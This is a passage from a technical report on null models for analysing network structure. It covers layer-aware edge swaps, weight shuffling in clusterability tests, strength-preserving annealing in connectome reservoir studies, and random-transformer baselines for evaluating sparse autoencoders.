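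After 50% pruning, models also kept a higher index with Small-World Allocation than with other methods. For Qwen3-8B, the index was about 1.6 before pruning, 0.92 after Small-World Allocation and 0.65 after even pruning. This comparison does depend on the null. The higher index may also be a side effect of better pruning, since a less damaged model should resemble the original in many ways.

### A rerun that keeps the layers

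Huang and colleagues report only summary values, but the models and datasets are public. Other researchers could therefore recompute the similarities between heads and test how much of the association depends on layers:

1. For each graph, count the edges within every layer and between every pair of layers.
2. Make null graphs by swapping edges only within the same layer or the same pair of layers, as Therianos did with cell classes, and reject any swap that would join a head to itself.
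3. Recalculate the index for all six models and seven checkpoints, and report it beside the layer-blind index.
4. Build a graph from layer distance alone, as Bialonski and colleagues did with sensor distance, and calculate its layer-blind index.

These swaps also keep each head's degree, which matters because S is a sum of canonical correlations. A head with more varied queries has more terms in that sum, so it tends to have more edges for that reason alone.

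This null could also be too strict. If nearly all pairs of heads in neighbouring layers have edges, few swaps are possible and the index will be close to 1 whatever the model has learned. The rerun should therefore report the share of edges that can move and include a looser null that keeps only the number of edges in each layer and layer pair.

If the index still rises as the loss falls, clustering beyond the layer pattern is associated with better reasoning. The rerun would then need a null based on random correlations, to check whether the triangles that correlation creates explain the clustering. If the index is close to 1 for every model under the looser null as well, the published association comes from how similarity varies between layers. That would still be a real difference between strong and weak models, but a simpler one than small-world organization among heads. Qwen3-4B and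 Qwen3-8B are the most useful pair to check first, because a difference between them can't come from the number of layers or heads.

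## Shuffling trained weights within layers: the test for clustered neurons

Edge swaps can't change a fully connected layer, because there is only one way to connect every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. Zlatic, Bianconi and colleagues (2008) found a milder form of this problem in world trade data in *On the rich-club effect in dense and weighted networks*. About half of all pairs of countries traded in 1970, and the rich-club ratio stayed close to 1, mostly because so few rewired graphs were possible.

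A null for a fully connected layer therefore has to leave the edges in place and move the weights. The best-known test of this kind looks for clusters, which are groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. It first appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Filan, Casper and colleagues superseded that paper with a larger study, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Both papers studied image classifiers, most of them tiny by current standards, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method's strengths and faults apply to networks of any size.

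### The normalised cut

The test ignores the direction and sign of each connection and uses the absolute value of its weight. For a group of neurons X, let cut(X) be the total weight of the edges that leave the group, and let vol(X) be the sum of its neurons' strengths, counting incoming and outgoing edges together. For k groups, the normalised cut is

n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(X_k)/vol(X_k).

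Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary, so a low n-cut means strong clustering.

Suppose a network has neurons a and b in layer 1, c and d in layer 2, and e and f in layer 3. The four connections along the pathways a–c–e and b–d–f each have weight 0.9, and the four that cross between pathways each have weight 0.1. If each pathway is a group, the weights of the crossing connections add up to 0.4 and each group has a volume of 4. The n-cut is 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2.

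Shuffling the weights between layers 2 and 3 can give c→e and d→e weight 0.9, and c→f and d→f weight 0.1. The best division is then {a, c, f} and {b, d, e}. Edges with a total weight of 1.2 cross it, and the two groups have volumes 3.2 and 4.8, so the n-cut rises to 1.2/3.2 + 1.2/4.8 = 0.625.

There are 36 ways to arrange the weights within the two layer pairs. The average n-cut is 0.54, but six arrangements reach 0.2, which gives a p-value of 6/36, or 0.17. Six neurons are too few for a convincing result, even with two nearly separate pathways.

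### Clustering and shuffling a real network

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for a large network, so both studies used spectral clustering, which approximates it:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the neurons' strengths on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Use each neuron's k entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates.
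4. Group neurons with nearby coordinates, using the standard k-means algorithm.

If the network consisted of k separate pieces, all neurons in a piece would have the same coordinates. The 2020 study used 4 clusters and 320 shuffles per network, and the 2021 study used 12 clusters and 50 shuffles. Each shuffled network gets its own clustering, because the trained network's groups would fit it poorly.

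Several shuffles are possible, and they keep different features. In the table, a row of the weight matrix holds one neuron's outgoing weights.

| What moves | Layer's set of weights | Mask and degrees | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries in the matrix | Kept | Only the number of edges | Lost |
| Non-zero entries in the matrix | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| All entries within each row | Kept | Only out-degrees | Outgoing kept |
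| Non-zero entries within each row | Kept | Kept | Outgoing kept |

The main test in both studies moves all entries. The within-row version follows Opsahl, Colizza and colleagues (2008), in *Prominence and control*, who shuffled the weights on each node's outgoing links so that busy airports stayed busy in the null graphs. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) does the same for incoming weights. It places the weights of one branch of a model neuron on randomly chosen inputs, 2,000 times, and measures how evenly they spread over 20 blocks of inputs. The branch keeps its number of inputs and its total weight. (Keeping incoming and outgoing strengths at once requires a different method.)

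### Results for fully connected networks

The networks in the 2020 study had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and were pruned to 90% sparsity after training. Half were trained with dropout, which silences random neurons at each training step. The table shows how many networks out of ten had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles.

| Dataset | Dropout | Unpruned, all entries | Pruned, all entries | Pruned, non-zero entries |
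|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Without dropout, all ten unpruned CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than every one of their shuffles, as were five of the ten after pruning.

The last column matters most for pruned networks. On Fashion-MNIST without dropout, the count falls from ten to zero once the shuffle keeps the mask. The arrangement of weights probably still has some effect, because the ten p-values lie between 0.034 and 0.252. If it had none, the chance that ten independent networks would all score that low is about one in a million. But the effect is much weaker than it appears under the first shuffle.

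With dropout, the mask accounts for most of the clustering. On Fashion-MNIST, the average n-cut was 2.02 after shuffling all entries, 1.79 after shuffling only the non-zero ones, and 1.73 in the trained networks. Keeping the mask closes about 77% of the gap between the fully shuffled and trained networks, and 67% on MNIST. This comparison can't separate the effect of each neuron's degrees from that of the exact wiring, because the mask fixes both. Edge swaps within each pair of layers could separate them, since a pruned network has missing connections that the swaps can fill.

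The p-values look faulty. With 320 shuffles, a p-value of 0.034 means that 10 shuffles scored at least as low as the trained network, 0.065 means 20, and 0.097 means 30. Every p-value in the study's tables for individual networks corresponds to a multiple of ten shuffles. The most likely explanation, inferred here from the published values, is that the program drew only 32 different shuffles and counted each one ten times. If so, the lowest possible p-value was 1/33, or 0.03, not the reported 0.003. The agreement across ten networks would still be strong evidence.

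Filan and colleagues repeated the test with new networks and added two common penalties on large weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and L2 the sum of their squares. These are the average n-cuts for Fashion-MNIST, with 12 clusters:

| Training | Unpruned | Its shuffles | Pruned | Its shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 9.88 | 10.08 | 8.69 | 9.03 |
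| Dropout | 9.70 | 10.05 | 8.11 | 9.13 |
| L1 | 8.41 | 7.21 | 9.94 | 4.59 |
| L2 | 9.47 | 9.19 | 8.52 | 8.75 |

In the first two rows, all five networks were more clustered than all 50 shuffles, both before and after pruning. Dividing by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves it. For pruned networks with dropout, that share is 68%, compared with 76% in the shuffles, so even the most clustered of these networks are far from being made of separate modules.

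Other experiments link the effect to learning. Pruned networks that failed to learn random labels were no more clustered than their shuffles, while all ten that memorised 3,000 random images without dropout were more clustered than every shuffle. Filan and colleagues also made images from two digits side by side. The pruned networks' n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffle mean when the label depended on the sum of two different digits, so that a network could process each half separately, but only 0.11 below when both halves showed the same digit.

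The result also depends on the number of clusters. With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, probably because cutting between layers gives the lowest n-cut of any division of a deep network in two. That n-cut depends only on each layer's total weight, which shuffling within layers does not change. If all five weight matrices had the same total, a cut through the middle one would give an n-cut of 0.4, close to the observed 0.31 to 0.33. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 networks less well, because nine in ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, though only by 2% to 6% on average.

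### Strong neurons and dead neurons

A network can have a low n-cut compared with the first shuffle without having separate pathways. Suppose that in the six-neuron network, c receives weights of 0.9 from both a and b and sends 0.1 to both e and f, while d receives 0.1 from both a and b and sends 0.9 to both e and f. Neurons a and b now have identical connections, and so do e and f. The groups {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} still give an n-cut of 0.2, because c has strong inputs and d has strong outputs. Each layer contains the same weights as before, so the 36 shuffles are also the same, and the test can't distinguish this network from the one with two pathways.

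The clustering in this example can disappear without changing what the network computes. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't affect the network's output. If we divide c's incoming weights by 3 and multiply its outgoing weights by 3, and do the reverse for d, all eight weights become 0.3 and the n-cut rises to 1. Filan and colleagues correct for this rescaling when they train networks to be clustered, but describe no such correction for the main test.

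We can see the problem by using a shuffle that keeps the strengths of c and d. Shuffling each middle neuron's incoming weights among themselves, and its outgoing weights among themselves, changes nothing because the weights in each group are equal. Every null graph has an n-cut of 0.2, so strengths explain the whole effect.

Strong neurons can also raise the n-cut. If c has all four large weights, the best division has an n-cut of 1.04, the highest of any arrangement.

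Dead neurons, which have lost all their connections to pruning, have a similar effect. Both studies leave them out of the graph, but shuffling all entries can reconnect them. Suppose two layers have four neurons each, and pruning leaves two live neurons per layer, joined by all four possible edges, which have equal weight. Splitting this graph into two clusters gives an n-cut of 1. Of the 1,820 ways to place four edges between the layers, 1,200 leave the graph in separate pieces, which gives an n-cut of 0. The pruned network looks unusually hard to divide only because its edges share fewer neurons.

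This probably helps explain the L1 results. L1 regularisation pushes many weights towards zero, and the large ones that remain may be concentrated on a few neurons. Shuffling would scatter them into small, nearly separate groups. That would lower the n-cut of the shuffled networks, which is 4.59, compared with 9.94 for the trained network. Shuffling only the non-zero entries would keep dead neurons dead, but it would still scatter the large weights.

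### Shuffling between channels

In a convolutional network, a filter slice connects each pair of channels; in a 3 × 3 filter, the slice has nine weights. Filan and colleagues add up the absolute values of the weights in each slice to get one edge weight. They then shuffle these sums among the channel pairs of a layer, which is equivalent to moving whole slices.

Shuffling individual weights instead would put nine unrelated weights in each slice, so the slices' sums would vary much less than in the trained network. Trained slices that are strong or weak as a whole would then be mistaken for evidence of clusters.

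None of 40 small pruned networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Among pruned VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, all five with dropout did, as did four of five with both dropout and L2 regularisation. None of the VGG-16 networks trained without regularisation did, and their average n-cut was 8.13, compared with 3.60 for their shuffles.

Each of six larger networks trained on ImageNet was more clustered than at least 98 of its 100 shuffles, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318, less than 1% below its shuffle mean of 6.375, but its z-score was −57 because the standard deviation of the shuffles was only 0.001. VGG-16 had a z-score of only −22, although its n-cut was 5% below its shuffle mean.

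### From unusual graphs to useful groups

Filan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, restates the 2021 results without revising them. In a separate paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the clusters matter to how the network functions. Without shuffling the weights, they compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were unusually important for accuracy more often than random groups were, though they were not always more important on average. This null doesn't match strengths either, so a cluster could be important just because its neurons have large weights.

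Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, examined small networks trained to navigate grid worlds. They found that a standard clustering program split modules incorrectly, partly because its built-in null ignores layers. Under that null, the expected edge weight between neurons with strengths s_i and s_j is s_i s_j / 2m, where m is the network's total weight. In the six-neuron example, the expected weight between a and b is 1 × 1 / 8 = 0.125, even though they share a layer and can't connect. They instead scored modules by how little weight leaves them and how well they match groups of neurons with correlated activity. They then changed the weights of individual modules to see how behaviour responded.

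*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies behavioural tests to Llama-3.1-8B and reports thousands of neuron communities for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within at least one layer.

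## Separating wiring from weight placement

When researchers rewire a weighted graph, they must also reassign every weight. The null graphs therefore differ from the original both in which nodes connect and in which connections are strong. If the original graph looks unusual compared with the null graphs, either difference could be the reason.

In the eight-node example, the edges from layer 2 to layer 3 are d→g (0.8), d→h (0.3), e→g (0.6) and f→h (0.5). The only possible swap between these layers replaces e→g and f→h with e→h and f→g. If each weight stays with its source, as in Therianos's study, the out-strengths stay the same, but g's in-strength falls from 1.4 to 1.3 and h's rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If each weight stays with its target instead, the in-strengths stay the same, but e and f exchange out-strengths. No placement of the four weights after the swap preserves every strength.

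### Rank matching

Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, introduced a null that keeps the degrees and the set of weights exactly and the strengths approximately. The program first rewires the graph with edge swaps and takes all the weights off. It then puts them back in these steps:

1. Calculate each node's residual strength, which is its original strength minus the weights already on its edges.
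2. Rank the empty edges by the product of their end nodes' residual strengths, and rank the unused weights by size.
3. Pick an empty edge at random and give it the weight with the same rank.
4. Repeat until every edge has a weight.

In the rewired block, the products are 1.54 for d→g, 0.88 for d→h, 0.70 for f→g and 0.48 for e→h. If the program picks d→g first, that edge gets the largest weight, 0.8, which leaves d with a remaining strength of 0.3. The edge d→h then drops from second place to last and ends up with a weight of 0.3, so d keeps its original strength of 1.1.

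Rubinov and Sporns tested the method on 18 networks of correlated brain activity, each with 112 regions. Node strengths in the null graphs correlated with those in the original networks at 0.993 for positive weights and 0.996 for negative weights.

Some later studies use a shortcut that ranks the edges only once, by the original strengths, and assigns all the weights in that order. In the block, d→h then stays second and gets 0.6. The table shows the resulting strengths, with the original values in the column headings. The error is the sum of the squared differences from those values.

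| Placement on the new edges | d (1.1) | e (0.6) | f (0.5) | g (1.4) | h (0.8) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay with their sources | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Weights stay with their targets | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| One-pass rank matching | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

The average error over all 24 placements is 0.38, and the first two rows have the lowest errors. Rubinov and Sporns's procedure reaches 0.02 whenever it starts with d→g, but other starting edges can give an error as high as 0.20.

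### Annealing

Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024), in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, search for a good placement directly. After the edge swaps, their program repeatedly exchanges the weights of two random edges to reduce the error

E = Σ (s_null − s_real)²,

where s is a node's strength and the sum runs over all nodes. (Their own version divides by the number of nodes.) The program accepts every exchange that lowers E. It accepts one that raises the error to E′ with probability exp(−(E′ − E)/T), so that it doesn't get stuck in a poor arrangement. The temperature T starts at 1,000 and halves after each of 100 stages of 10,000 proposals, so in the later stages the program accepts almost nothing but improvements.

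On each of four networks of human brain connections, the average rank correlation between null and original strengths was at least 0.996, higher than with Rubinov and Sporns's method. Strengths are harder to match in very sparse networks and in those with a few very large weights. A node with only one edge, such as e in the block, needs that edge's weight to equal its whole strength.

The choice of null also changed a finding about rich clubs. In data from Lausanne, Milisav and colleagues found that the connections among high-degree regions were significantly strong only when compared with the annealed null graphs. Those regions have many weak, long-range connections, so their strengths are lower than their degrees suggest. A null that keeps only degrees gives those regions too much weight, which hides how strong the connections among them are.

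### The newborn study

In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) asked how much a network can gain from brain wiring before it learns anything. They used reservoir computing, in which the recurrent connections stay fixed and training adjusts only a linear readout of the network's activity. If two reservoirs differ only in their fixed connections, those connections must explain any difference in performance. The task, NARMA-10, was to reproduce the output of a nonlinear equation that depends on the previous ten steps.

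The adult graphs came from 200 people in the Human Connectome Project and had 83 brain regions as nodes. The newborn graphs came from 524 infants and had 90 regions. Each weight is the number of nerve fibres joining two regions, as estimated from brain scans. The edges have no direction, so these graphs have no layer order to keep.

The study compared each brain with three kinds of null graph, all of which keep the degrees and the set of weights. The first places the weights at random without matching node strengths, the second matches strengths with one-pass rank matching, and the third matches them with annealing. In the adult graphs, the strengths correlated with the originals at 0.876 after one-pass matching and 0.9998 after annealing.

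To separate the two effects, Bertamini and colleagues also applied each null's weight rule to the brain's original wiring. Let s be the original graph's score, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the null scores. If s̄ is the average score of the original wiring with weights placed by the null's rule, then

(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ.

The left side is the usual z-score. The first term on the right measures the effect of wiring by comparing two wirings whose weights follow the same rule. The second measures the effect of weight placement by comparing two sets of weight positions on the same wiring. The equation is true by simple algebra, but it doesn't fully separate the two effects. If the real weights suit the real wiring particularly well, that benefit counts entirely as weight placement.

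The average s̄ needs many draws. A single random placement adds noise of about one z-unit, and depending on the draw, the mean wiring effect in five adults came out anywhere from 0.01 to 2.07. Bertamini and colleagues used 50 draws per graph for the main comparison, which gave these results for the five adults (positive values mean that the brain did better):

| Null | Usual z-score | Wiring alone | Share due to weight placement |
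|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.78 | 1.06 | 40% |
| One-pass rank matching | 12.11 | 2.57 | 79% |
| Annealing | 3.37 | 0.77 | 77% |

Across all 200 adults, the shares were lower, at 28%, 75% and 56% respectively. The wiring effect against the first null in this group was 0.70, small but significantly above zero.

The annealed null matches strengths almost perfectly, so its large share must come from finer details of which edges are strong. Weight placement can also hide an effect of wiring. On a separate memory test, the five adults seemed to do worse than the random-weight null graphs (z = −2.76), but the wiring term alone was slightly positive (0.30).

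### Why one-pass matching gave a z-score of 12

One-pass matching always puts the largest weights between the strongest nodes. The correlation between an edge's weight and the strengths of its end nodes was 0.987 in those null graphs, compared with 0.437 in the real brains. The method recovers strengths poorly because it doesn't account for the weight a node already has. In the block, d ends up with 1.4 instead of 1.1, and e with 0.3 instead of 0.6. Annealing checks the actual strengths after every exchange, so it can correct such errors.

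The extra weight between hubs also affects performance on the task through the spectral radius, the size of a matrix's largest eigenvalue. Researchers usually rescale every reservoir to the same spectral radius, here 0.95, to keep its activity in a useful range. Strong connections between hubs raise the spectral radius, so the rescaling shrinks all the weights more. After rescaling, the average strength was 0.489 in the real brains, 0.501 in the annealed graphs and 0.263 in the one-pass null graphs, so the connections in the one-pass graphs were only about half as strong as those in the brains they were compared with.

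*Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in reservoirs built from the 297 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Graphs with different spectral radii need different scaling factors to reach the same radius, so rescaling cannot equalise both the radius and the factor. The paper's comparisons therefore measure the joint effect of structure and rescaling.

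Bertamini and colleagues also ran Rubinov and Sporns's full procedure on the five adults. It recovered strengths much better than the shortcut (0.992), and the z-score fell from about 12 to 3.42. Wiring accounted for only 0.13 of the 3.42, and weight placement for the remaining 96%. The evidence that adult wiring helps therefore depends heavily on which null is used.

### What remains of the newborn result

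The wiring effect was larger in newborns than in adults, with a mean across all 524 infants of 2.28 against the random-weight null and 4.93 against the annealed null. The two datasets used different brain regions and processing methods, so this difference doesn't show that newborn wiring is better than adult wiring.

The effect was present in infants born between 23 and 42 weeks of gestation, and gestational age at birth explained less than 2% of its variation. All the infants had a postmenstrual age of at least 37 weeks when scanned, so those born early had had weeks of experience outside the womb. The study therefore can't show what the wiring was like before any experience.

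The effect isn't specific to brains either. Bertamini and colleagues built Watts–Strogatz graphs, which start as a regular ring and have some edges rewired at random, with the same size, weights and strengths as the newborn graphs. The wiring effect was 0.89 higher in these graphs than in the newborn graphs when measured against the random-weight null, and indistinguishable when measured against the annealed null. When more random rewiring removed the small-world structure, the effect fell from 3.18 to 0.08. High clustering with short paths seems to be enough to produce the effect.

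The result also depends on the ridge penalty, which discourages large readout weights. Training used a very small penalty. In five infants born at term, raising it from 0.000001 to 1 reduced the effect against the random-weight null from 2.38 to 0.10. The effect against the annealed null persisted, ranging from 1.49 to 5.11.

Another weakness of the z-scores against the random-weight null is that the standard deviation in the denominator mostly reflects weight placement, even though the numerator no longer does. Shuffling weights on a newborn's unchanged wiring made the scores vary 1.14 times as much as they did across the whole null ensemble. Bertamini and colleagues recommend using the raw difference in error for important conclusions.

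### A version for layered networks

None of these studies randomises a layered DAG in this way. The following adaptation is a construction proposed here, and it still needs testing on real networks:

1. Rewire the graph with swaps that stay within each pair of layers.
2. Place each layer pair's own weights on its new edges at random.
3. Anneal each layer pair separately, exchanging weights only between edges in that pair.
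4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the original wiring, at least 25 times, to separate wiring from weight placement.

For edges from layer A to layer B, the error to minimise is

E_AB = Σ (out_null − out_real)² + Σ (in_null − in_real)²,

where the first sum covers the nodes in A, the second covers the nodes in B, and both count only the weights between these two layers. The null then keeps layer order, per-pair degrees and each layer pair's set of weights exactly, and per-pair strengths approximately. A looser version could match each node's total strengths by using one error for the whole graph, while still exchanging weights only within layer pairs.

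Existing software needs changes to do this. The directed annealing program in netneurotools, a Python library, exchanges weights between any two edges, and its rewiring step also ignores layers. Milisav and colleagues describe a variant that exchanges weights only among one node's outgoing edges. If the rewiring swaps have left every weight with its source node, out-strengths stay exact and the program has to match only in-strengths. In a layered network, the exchanges would also have to be limited to edges into the same later layer.

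In the block from layer 2 to layer 3, annealing the new wiring would give one of the two placements with an error of 0.02. On the original wiring, only the original placement has an error of zero, so successful annealing would restore it. The weight-placement term would then be zero, whatever the weights contribute. In a large layer pair, annealing is unlikely to find the original placement because there are so many near matches, but researchers should check how many weights return to their old edges.

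Ansmann and Lehnertz (2012), in *Constrained randomisation of weighted networks*, note that in a network with every possible edge, preserving both the exact weights and the exact strengths usually leaves only the original network. They let the weights change instead. Applied to a layer pair, their method would choose two sources, u and x, and two targets, v and y, then add a random amount to u→v and x→y and subtract it from u→y and x→v, which keeps every strength the same. The program limits the amount so that no weight becomes negative.

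In the six-neuron network with two pathways, neurons a and b each send 0.9 along their own pathway and 0.1 across. This method draws the a→c weight uniformly from 0 to 1, and that weight determines the other three. Weights at least as unequal as 0.9 and 0.1 occur 20% of the time, so the two pathways in this layer pair aren't very surprising given the strengths alone.

In a fully connected layer pair, the wiring term must be zero if we ignore signs, so any difference from the null comes from the weights.

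### Positive and negative weights

Trained networks have positive and negative weights, which can cancel when summed. A unit with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 has the same total as one with 0.1 and −0.1. Rubinov and Sporns therefore match positive and negative strengths separately, as do Milisav and colleagues in their supplement.

The program can also rewire a fully connected layer by rearranging the signs of its edges. If u→v and x→y are positive while u→y and x→v are negative, it can reverse all four signs. This changes the pattern of signs but keeps each unit's numbers of positive and negative edges. Rubinov and Sporns randomise their fully connected brain networks this way. In a layered network, the program would choose both sources from one layer and both targets from another, then anneal the positive and negative weights separately.

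Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on artificial networks in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to distinguish two kinds of image, treated each layer pair as a signed, weighted graph, and randomised it in seven ways without retraining. Accuracy stayed high only when the randomisation kept every edge's sign and the distributions of positive and negative degrees. On an easy task, moving weight magnitudes between edges while keeping the signs made almost no difference. On a hard task, reducing every weight to its sign brought accuracy down to chance, so the magnitudes mattered there.

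A null that moves the signs and sizes of weights together can't separate their effects. For a trained layer, researchers could first keep every sign in place and anneal only the sizes, then randomise the signs as well. The difference between the two nulls would estimate how much the pattern of signs contributes.

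## Untrained and re-randomised transformers as baselines

Edge swaps and weight shuffles rearrange the graph of a trained network, while a random-weight model provides a new graph. This model has the trained model's architecture but untrained weights. Researchers run it on the same text and build its graph with the same program. If an effect also appears in this graph, training isn't needed to explain it.

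A random-weight model keeps the layers and their order, the number of heads in each layer, the residual stream, the input and every step of the analysis, but not the trained graph's density, degrees or distribution of weights. Edge swaps preserve density and degrees exactly, but can't show whether the input text or the analysis program produced the effect. An untrained model can't do any tasks, so it is of little use as a baseline for an attribution graph that explains a correct answer.

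### Versions of a random model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained language models with four altered versions:

- Initialisation: the weights that the model had before its first training step.
- Redrawn weights: random numbers in place of every trained matrix, drawn from a normal distribution with that matrix's mean and variance.
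- Redrawn weights with trained embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps its embeddings (the vectors that represent each token, a word or piece of a word) and its output matrix.
- Random inputs: all the trained weights, but with a new random vector for each token every time it occurs.

Training changes the size of a model's weights by different amounts in different layers. A re-randomised model keeps the overall size of the trained weights in each layer, which an untrained model does not. Neither baseline keeps the few very large weights that a trained matrix may contain, but shuffling the trained weights within each layer would. Random inputs show how a measure behaves when the text carries no usable information.

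Heap and colleagues used these versions to test sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The nodes in attribution graphs come from a closely related kind of network, so the results also bear on what those nodes mean.

The models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activity had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what activates the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a piece of text were the ones that had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

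The trained and randomised models had similar scores, far above those for random inputs. Most of the results appear as curves, but an appendix lists 16 randomly chosen features for each version of Pythia-6.9B. The table gives averages calculated for this report from that list. Token entropy is higher when a feature responds to many different tokens.

| Version | Mean score | Mean token entropy, layers 12 to 28 |
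|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Redrawn weights | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Redrawn weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Initialisation | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Random inputs | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Sixteen features are too few to rank the first four versions, but the gap between them and random inputs is clear. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of trained and randomised models about equally well. On several measures, redrawn weights came closer to the trained model than initial weights did, probably because redrawing preserves the size of the trained weights.

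### Why the random models scored so well

A random network preserves much of the structure already present in text. Suppose an activity vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many possible factors, few of them active at once, and D assigns each factor a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few factors active. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with nonlinear steps also preserve this kind of structure, and may strengthen it.

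The most obvious factor is which token is present. In the model with redrawn weights, one feature in layer 24 responded to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.96. With trained embeddings, a feature in layer 28 responded to the ampersand and scored a perfect 1. Features like these are easy to explain. The trained model also had features such as one in layer 20 that responded to parts of celebrities' names, including "Dunham", "Jolie" and "Colman", and scored 0.90. The average score does not weight such features more heavily.

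An incorrect explanation can still score highly. In layer 16 of the model with redrawn weights, one feature responded to the letters "cou" in "couple" and in several French words, but its explanation, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946.

Interpretability researchers raised the point about single tokens soon after the study first appeared. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributes the similar scores to these easy features and quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. That model also had many single-token features, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of its other features and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone does.

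The token entropies support this reply. In the trained model, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomised models they still respond to only one or two. Heap and colleagues accept that trained models have more abstract features, and conclude only that a high average score is not enough evidence of learned computation. The baseline was useful here because it showed that the average score doesn't depend on training, and it helped to identify token entropy as a measure that does.

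### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activity. They froze the encoder at random values, froze the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

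| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't be used to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This is fair, but the partly frozen decoder is a weaker null than the fully frozen versions because it can still learn a great deal. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

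A test on artificial data supports the same conclusion without this problem. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with every feature equally common. One popular kind of autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. Another kind recovered 99.9% of the features, but only 43% when some were much rarer than others.

Small gaps between scores are also hard to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard set of tests and found two unfit for use and the rest noisier than researchers had assumed.

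Another approach is to test whether the same features return when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the activity of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. The features that almost never returned contributed little to reconstruction and resembled those of the random transformers. Explanations of these unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

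Measuring reproducibility also requires a null, because large dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares autoencoders with random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the random value.

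### Edges between attention heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues used a random-weight model as a baseline for a graph. Each attention head has two combined matrices. Its QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, by matching queries with keys. Its OV matrix determines what the head takes from those positions (the values) and writes to the residual stream. An earlier head A can affect a later head B in three ways:

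- through B's queries, with strength ‖OV_A QK_B‖;
- through B's keys, with strength ‖OV_A QK_Bᵀ‖;
- through B's values, with strength ‖OV_A OV_B‖.

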